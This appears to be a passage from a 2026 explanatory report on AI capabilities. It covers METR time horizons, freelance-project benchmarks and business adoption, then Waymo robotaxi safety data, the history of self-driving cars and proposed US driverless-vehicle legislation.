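Halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so raising the success rate from 50% to 80%, or four-to-one odds, requires a task one-fifth as long. The 50% horizon is useful to someone who can easily check the result and try again, while the 80% horizon or a stricter one is more useful to someone who can't. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because a few faulty tasks would ruin the estimate.

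A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The success rate is an average, so a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

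### When models outgrow the tasks

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and that METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

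With so few hard tasks, the horizon estimates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR recalculated its horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This raised the model's success rate, yet its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which pushed the two horizons apart. The same effect may explain part of the gap between Mythos Preview's two horizons, 16 hours and 3 hours.

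The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, though a systematic error could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

But some doublings of the time horizon can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

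In early September the estimate for Mythos Preview was still the newest on METR's page. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

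Horizons also look much shorter on work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and the companies may choose and time their tasks differently. A gap of this size is still plausible, because METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

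### Why models pass reasoning tests and fail projects

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in the same summer that Fable 5 failed 84 percent of the freelance projects. Project length probably does not explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer. The models still cannot transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finish some digital art and programming work in minutes that would take a person hours. Because difficulty for the models did not rise with the time people needed, the center decided that it could not calculate time horizons from the index.

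The type of work matters more. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, compared the index with two other tests of paid work.

| Test | Type of work | Average human time | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare AI and human work | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI applies a checklist | 30% |
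| RLI | Mostly visual and audio work | 29 hours | People compare AI and human work | 4% |

GDPval and the RLI both ask people to compare the AI's work with a professional's, but models did far better on GDPval, where the output is usually text or an office document. The RLI includes only projects that judges can inspect in a web browser. This favours design and video, which are hard for models, and excludes back-end programming, which they do well. The test computers also run Linux, so models can't use Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360 and must use free alternatives. Some of the failures may therefore be due more to the test setup than to the model.

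Models are also poor at checking visual work. A model can find mistakes in code by running it and reading the error message, but to find mistakes in a room design it has to look at the result. In one project, a client wanted floor plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen.

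The Center for AI Safety found a similar weakness when it built an AI judge to replace the human ones. The team adjusted the judge until it matched human scores for older models, but it then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent instead of 6.3 and Opus 4.8 at 18.8 percent instead of 8.3. The judge ranked the models well but accepted far too much bad work, because detecting a fake like the bathroom picture requires opening the 3D file in the right program. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's best computer use model". If Astra is much better at operating such programs, its score on the index could be well above 16 percent.

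Unclear instructions probably explain fewer of the systems' failures than one might expect, because reviewers removed projects with missing information and the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client. But a brief rarely states everything a professional would take for granted, such as what well-made prongs look like. METR likewise found that success on its software tasks dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

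A freelance project also succeeds only if every part is done correctly. Suppose a project has ten independent parts and a model gets each one right 83 percent of the time. The model will complete all ten in about 16 percent of projects. If its success rate on each part rose to 95 percent, it would complete about 60 percent of projects. Real projects are not this simple, but the example shows how a modest improvement in reliability could greatly increase the automation rate.

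### Would a perfect score mean automated jobs?

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on all three tests would not show that AI can replace people in whole jobs, because each task starts with one fixed set of instructions and ends with one delivery. Employees ask what a client wants, respond to feedback and take account of the company's policies and plans. Brand and Burnham expect models that do well on these tests to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with workers doing less of the task themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

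METR similarly notes that the human times in its own measure come from people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a new contractor's day of work than to an experienced employee's. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that most tasks lasting months require people to work together, while all of its test tasks are self-contained.

These objections concern what the tests can prove, and they don't show that AI is unable to do the rest of the job. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a system able to do all current remote work, without training for the particular tasks, would probably have general skills it could apply to new jobs. That may be right, but the index can't confirm it because it leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with people. The objections are also weaker for freelancers than for employees.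 A client who hires a freelancer has often already separated the project from the rest of the business, so a model that can do the project may replace the freelancer.

### How many firms use AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. McKinsey and the Census Bureau surveyed different groups of companies, so their percentages can't be combined.

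These figures are weak evidence about what AI can do. Firms take time to reorganise their work around a new tool, as they did with electric dynamos, and by the time they finish, a better model is usually available. Much of the use that the surveys counted in 2026 therefore probably involved older models or simple tasks. Profit is an even less direct measure of what AI can do. If competitors all adopt the same tool, they may have to pass the savings on to customers, and saving each employee an hour a week may never make a visible difference to a firm's accounts.

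Spending on freelancers should respond sooner, because a client can try AI on a single project without reorganising anything. If the automation rate kept rising for several years while clients still paid people for the same kinds of project, that would be a good reason to doubt that the index measures what clients want.

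## Driverless taxis: what is new and how safe they are

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxis now do a taxi driver's paid work for the public every day, without a worker in the vehicle. The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September, according to state regulators' data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

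### Machine steering is decades old

Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich fitted a van with cameras and computers, and in 1987 it drove itself at up to 96 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn. In 1995 one of their later cars drove itself for about 95 percent of a trip from Munich to Denmark in ordinary traffic, covering up to 158 km at a time without human help.

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer from camera images and a record of how a person had steered. In 1995 he and a colleague crossed the United States in a minivan. They worked the pedals, and a successor to ALVINN steered for 98 percent of the trip.

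DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then held three contests for vehicles with nobody inside. In the first, in 2004, the best entry covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile desert course. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a 60-mile course in a mock town with other traffic. Google hired engineers from these teams and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

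Driverless taxis fail the first test of novelty because the technique is not new, although sensors, computers and neural networks have improved greatly. The change came in October 2020, when Waymo let the public around Phoenix hail cars with nobody at the wheel. Driverless taxis pass the second test because a machine now does the whole task reliably enough to sell, and the third because no one in the car is responsible for driving. The fourth test is harder to apply because much vehicle safety law assumes a human driver.

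### Driver assistance and driverless service

The engineering society SAE International divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and stays responsible |
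| 3 | Drives in set conditions | Takes over when the machine asks |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Waymo's cars are at Level 4, while the "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software that Tesla sells to car owners is at Level 2. A person supervises Tesla's software, so its safety record is weak evidence of how it would drive alone.

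A Waymo car repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.
2. It works out its exact position by comparing what it senses with a detailed map made in advance.
3. It predicts what nearby people and vehicles might do over the next few seconds.
4. It plans a path and controls the steering, brakes and motor.

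The map limits where the service can run, and Waymo adds new kinds of road separately. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes these tests as the final step before offering freeway routes to riders.

When a car meets something it can't interpret, it can ask a person in a remote centre, who supplies information while the car still does the driving. Hubbard reports 161,824 such requests in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four per 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles.

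### Where the services run

Waymo operates in 14 cities after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, reported by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to roughly 3,700 cars, of which about 2,100 are in California. They include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. If cars elsewhere are as busy as those in California, Waymo gives a little over 600,000 rides a week nationally. The national total is uncertain, however, because Herger's title suggests four million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week.

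Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the car. By late July 2026 its cars had driven 380,000 miles with no employee on board, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). Waymo covers that distance in less than a day. Amazon's Zoox opened a free service in Las Vegas in September 2025 using a vehicle with no steering wheel. In China, Baidu said in late 2025 that its Apollo Go service had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week, close to Waymo's number at the time. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis there and have expanded to the Middle East. None of these companies publishes crash and mileage data as detailed as Waymo's, so the evidence below applies only to Waymo unless otherwise stated.

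### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent. Waymo does not show the two totals behind these figures, but the unrounded reduction of 94.82 percent implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes (55 / 0.9482) and that Waymo's cars had 3.

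Waymo's rates for each city show where the three crashes happened.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Expected serious crashes | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **271.3** | **58** | **3** |

The expected numbers for the cities add up to 57 because they come from rounded rates. With only three crashes, luck could have changed the result noticeably. The usual 95 percent interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85 to 99 percent.

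The same calculation gives about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with 1,024 expected. The largest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of the expected 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, from an expected 169 to 88, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo built the human benchmark

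Comparing raw crash counts with those of human drivers would be misleading because driverless operators have to report any contact. By that standard, Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Human drivers in four of its cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, but that figure leaves out minor crashes that nobody reported.

Waymo's researchers therefore compare only outcomes that both sets of records include, such as injuries and airbag deployments. They use police crash reports and mileage estimates from the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They count vehicles in crashes instead of crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the total mileage includes both vehicles' miles.

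They also assume that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers, which raises the benchmark by nearly half. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 74 percent. The serious-injury figure does not use the correction, but it may leave out some crashes, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if police report it as serious, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Ten more serious crashes would still leave the rate 78 percent below the benchmark.

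### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo employees produced the method and the results. They published the method in peer-reviewed journals and made the data available to download, but critics wanted a study by someone else. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, released one in July 2026. Its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22 percent were serious enough for a person to report to the police (Carrier Management, 2026). Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these more serious crashes, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles according to Smart Cities Dive, 68 percent below the human rate.

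The advantage varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin result means little because it rests on 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have had about two crashes, according to Collision Repair Mag. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The studies cover different years, but the gap between 35 and 90 percent suggests that Waymo's advantage there is greater for injury crashes than for minor ones.

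Empty cars account for part of Waymo's advantage in injuries. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of its miles in California had no rider aboard, so there was no one in the car to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of similar severity across all operators. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people aboard, the 28 percent rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. They do not easily explain two other figures. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes are also 82 percent below the benchmark. Its injury crashes involving pedestrians are 93 percent below the benchmark.

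The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars. That suits a city deciding whether robotaxis would make it safer, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver would want a different comparison. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data for that. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the nearest substitute, a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

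Waymo's totals count every crash regardless of fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a June 2026 report of a speeding SUV hitting a Waymo that had stopped at a red light. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Jang's results suggest that it is common for the other vehicle to hit the driverless car. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. IIHS found that other drivers ran into Waymos 40 percent less often than into human-driven cars, even though abrupt braking could cause driverless cars to be struck more often.

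Together, these findings are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same city streets. They do not cover freeways, snow or other companies' cars.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Deaths are so rare that a fleet has to drive very far before their absence means much. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far for the research organisation RAND. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the number of death-free miles needed for confidence C is:

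n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R is 1 − 0.0000000109. For 95 percent confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.00 and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June, just short of this distance, and at more than four million miles a week it passed 275 million in July. But the miles also have to be free of deaths, and at least two crashes involving Waymos were fatal. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the rider, who died. These crashes are probably two of the three in Waymo's serious-injury total.

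Waymo therefore does not meet RAND's condition. With two deaths, the same method would require about 580 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, and two is too close to three to show whether Waymo is safer.

The condition is harsh on Waymo because it counts a death in full even when other vehicles were involved and the Waymo did not cause the crash, whereas the human rate divides total deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. The threshold also depends on which human death rate is used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and a rate of 1.4 would lower the threshold to about 214 million miles. Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which would raise the threshold to about 300 million miles.

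Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent takes much longer, if the rate is similar to that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would require 8.8 billion miles of driving and 96 deaths. At Waymo's pace in mid-2026, driving that far would take about 42 years. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release and would need other kinds of evidence. The strong results on injuries came mostly from carrying paying customers. Waymo justifies each release beforehand with a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

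More deaths will make the record harder to interpret. In August 2026 a pedestrian in Dallas died after an SUV threw them into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). Waymo's June totals do not include that crash.

### Failures that a crash rate can miss

By December 2025 the school district in Austin had recorded Waymo vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times, including some after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this. Waymo then recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update the software again. No child was hurt, so the injury figures do not include these violations. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

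On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. This comparison starts when the child appeared, so it does not show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time.

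When a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the dead signals as four-way stops, but many first sent confirmation requests to remote staff. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that a deputy constable in Dallas had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion.

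The power cut shows that one weakness can stop hundreds of driverless cars at once, because a fleet runs the same software and depends on the same remote staff. Human drivers do not pose this risk in the same way, since they make different mistakes at different times. Shared software also makes faults easier to fix, because a single update can correct every car.

A company's conduct after a failure can matter as much as the failure. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

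### What companies promised between 2012 and 2018

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
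| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | People still drove almost all Lyft rides in 2021 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in mid-2026 and gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September |

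Brin was about three years early, which is fairly good for a forecast of this kind. The others were much further off, mostly because they predicted large numbers of cars or driving without geographical limits. The people who made them also had products to sell or investors to attract.

The forecasters had seen real demonstrations, but a taxi service has to work almost every time, not just once on a route its developers choose. Dickmanns's car drove at most 158 km (about 100 miles) without help in 1995. Human drivers in Waymo's cities drive about 620,000 miles between crashes in which an airbag deploys. Needing help is not the same as crashing, but the two distances give a sense of how much work remained once the cars could drive well. Most of that work concerned rare events, as the White House report predicted in 2016.

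### Did driving need general AI?

Waymo's record shows that a narrow system, one that can't do most other cognitive work, can drive more safely than the average person in selected cities. Slow progress in the late 2010s had led some engineers to suspect that driving would require something close to general AI. A driver has to understand a police officer's gestures, guess that a ball in the road may mean a child is behind it, and handle situations that nobody has described in advance. Waymo's sensors cover every direction and its computers work without fatigue, which makes up for some of the understanding the system lacks.

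The result depends on conditions that Waymo chose. Its cars stay on mapped roads in mild climates, and staff help when a scene is confusing. The remaining failures, such as those at dead traffic lights and closed ramps, often involve situations that a person would understand at once from general knowledge. A Level 5 car, which would have to drive beyond mapped roads without staff to help, might still need much broader intelligence, but nobody has built one, so this is unknown.

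The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is also becoming less clear. Waymo now trains its system partly in a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates many kinds of interactive scenes. Progress in general-purpose models may therefore help narrow systems like Waymo's handle rare events better, even if those systems can still only drive.

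## Safety law for vehicles without a driver

American law regulates the vehicle and the driver separately. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, and carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles comply. States test and license drivers, write traffic laws and decide who pays after a crash. In a driverless car, the driver is software built into the vehicle, so this division no longer works. States have no driving test for software, and no federal standard yet covers how well it drives.

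### Rules that assume a person

The federal braking standard for cars requires a foot control. When NHTSA accepted software as the "driver" in 2016, it said it could not remove that requirement through interpretation. Other standards refer to manual controls indirectly. For example, the test for electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, specifies how far to turn the steering wheel.

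NHTSA has begun to rewrite these rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in June the agency proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the same performance requirements. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, also wants to remove or amend the rule on mirrors. He said that no federal standard requires a steering wheel, though some indirect references to one may have to change.

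Waymo's cars comply with the old standards because they still have steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo needed no federal permission to take the driver out. A company that also removes the pedals has to ask for an exemption, even if its software drives better than Waymo's.

To get an exemption for a vehicle that does not comply with federal safety standards, a company usually has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that does. Federal law limits the exemption to 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months, and to two years at a time. In 2020 Nuro, a delivery company, became the first to get one for a driverless vehicle, a small van that carried only goods. General Motors applied for exemptions for two passenger vehicles without manual controls, in 2018 and 2022, but withdrew both applications before the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had decided. In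 2025 NHTSA let Amazon's Zoox demonstrate its vehicle under a separate type of exemption, which did not cover paid rides.

A cap of 2,500 vehicles makes sense for an experiment because it limits the harm if the regulator has misjudged the vehicle. But few carmakers can recover the cost of a new design from so few sales, so the cap is much less suitable for a business.

### Tickets and liability

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because the state's citation rules were written for human drivers. Since July 2026 California officers have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company instead. The company must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit. Texas had already solved this problem in 2017 by treating the owner of the automated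 driving system as the operator under traffic law. A newer Texas law also requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

Liability is harder to settle when software was driving. After an ordinary crash, the injured person tries to show that the driver was careless, so that the driver's insurer will pay. After a driverless crash, the injured person can sue the operator for negligence or the manufacturer for selling a defective product, but proving a defect usually takes expert witnesses and access to the company's records. The defendant is easy to identify when one company writes the software and runs the fleet, as Waymo does. If the car is privately owned, the owner, the carmaker and the software supplier could each blame the others.

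In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors on the simpler ground that one of its Cruise test cars had itself driven negligently. The company settled, so the court never decided whether a car can be negligent. Federal standards do not answer the question either, because a manufacturer can comply with all of them and still owe damages under state law.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

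Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the main federal proposal, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 5 February. It covers automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5 of the SAE scale.

The bill would ban the sale of such a system unless its manufacturer has a safety case. This document must support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system will not present "an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". It has to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, the analysis of hazards and the criteria for acceptable performance. It must also explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies:

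- It can detect pedestrians, cyclists, emergency vehicles and school buses, and respond appropriately.
- It recognises when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for.
- At Levels 4 and 5, it can bring itself to a safe stop.
- It can obey state and local traffic laws.

This list is close to a driving test for software, but the manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria and judges whether it has met them. NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked. The bill lets NHTSA set requirements for what the safety case contains and gives it until 30 September 2027 to issue a safety standard. If NHTSA misses that date, it must send Congress a report explaining why.

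Under the bill, passengers in a vehicle built only for driverless use must be able to order a safe stop and get out. If they can, no federal standard may require controls that only a human driver would need. This would remove the main reason for seeking an exemption. The bill's table of contents has no section on the exemption cap, though news reports often link the bill to a higher cap of 90,000 vehicles a year, 36 times the present one. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* attributes that figure to a separate draft by Chairman Guthrie, which would also let exemptions last five years.

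The bill would also create a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, the repository would put NHTSA's existing order on crash reporting into law, and states and cities could no longer demand duplicate reports. California also collects figures on empty miles and requests for remote help, and researchers would lose a lot if "duplicate" were defined broadly enough to let companies stop supplying them.

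The most disputed part of the bill is its override of state law. According to the law firm Sidley in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, no state or city could prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making or selling an automated vehicle that has a safety case. The bill would clearly override a state ban on sales, but its effect on a rule requiring a human behind the wheel is less clear. Such a rule concerns how people use the vehicle, so courts would have to decide whether it amounts to a partial ban.

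A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) attributed the vote to the full committee, but the action record in The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* shows that it was a subcommittee vote and lists nothing after it. In June the full committee had still not reached a bipartisan agreement, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

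### Driverless trucks in the highway bill

Rules for driverless trucks advanced more easily. Peters and colleagues report that on 22 May the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2. The whole House did not take this vote, although the title of their article suggests it did. The five-year, $580 billion highway and transit bill contains the first federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles that cross state lines.

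The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. This test is more definite than "unreasonable risk", but it doesn't specify which human drivers to compare against.

Unlike the SELF DRIVE Act, the bill has detailed rules for the people who would still operate or monitor the vehicles. A human operator would have to be on board when a vehicle carries placarded hazardous materials or mainly children. Remote drivers would need a commercial licence and have to work in the United States, and the time they spent monitoring a truck would count towards their legal limit on driving hours. A committee including labour, industry, police and safety advocates would recommend how many trucks one person may monitor. The bill would also allow warning beacons on the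 cab in place of the warning devices that a driver must now get out and put on the road when a truck breaks down.

The lopsided vote is weak evidence of agreement about driverless trucks, because members were voting on funding for roads, bridges and transit nationwide. It does suggest the trucking rules were not controversial enough to put that funding at risk.

BUILD America 250 would replace the highway law of 2021, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In July the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, postponed the full House vote until after the August recess, as Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves*. Congress then extended the highway and transit programmes until 11 December but did not renew the 2021 law's guaranteed advance funding, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). Wood (2026) reports in *Division J Coalition Urges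 Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* that a coalition of transport groups was still lobbying on 2 December over the next extension and the "eventual reauthorization".

Neither bill is therefore law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if it has not passed a bill by then, the bill will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Who objects, and why

Companies want one national rule instead of differing state laws. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo has pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act against union resistance. The case for a national rule is strongest for long-distance trucks, which may cross several states in a day, and weaker for robotaxis, which mostly stay in one metropolitan area. The Eno Center for Transportation points out that services have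 kept growing without a federal law.

Supporters also argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths, since human error plays a part in most crashes. Waymo's injury record supports this argument for its own vehicles, but a national law would apply equally to companies that have published far less evidence.

Unions are concerned about drivers' jobs as well as safety. In California the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed bills to require a trained human in every heavy automated truck. The legislature passed one in 2023 and another in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A human on board might prevent some accidents, but would also remove most of the savings that make driverless trucks attractive. Training grants like those in BUILD America 250 could address lost jobs more directly, although they would not fully make up for losing a job. The dispute has since spread to other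 states. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as driverless trucks move from testing to regular use.

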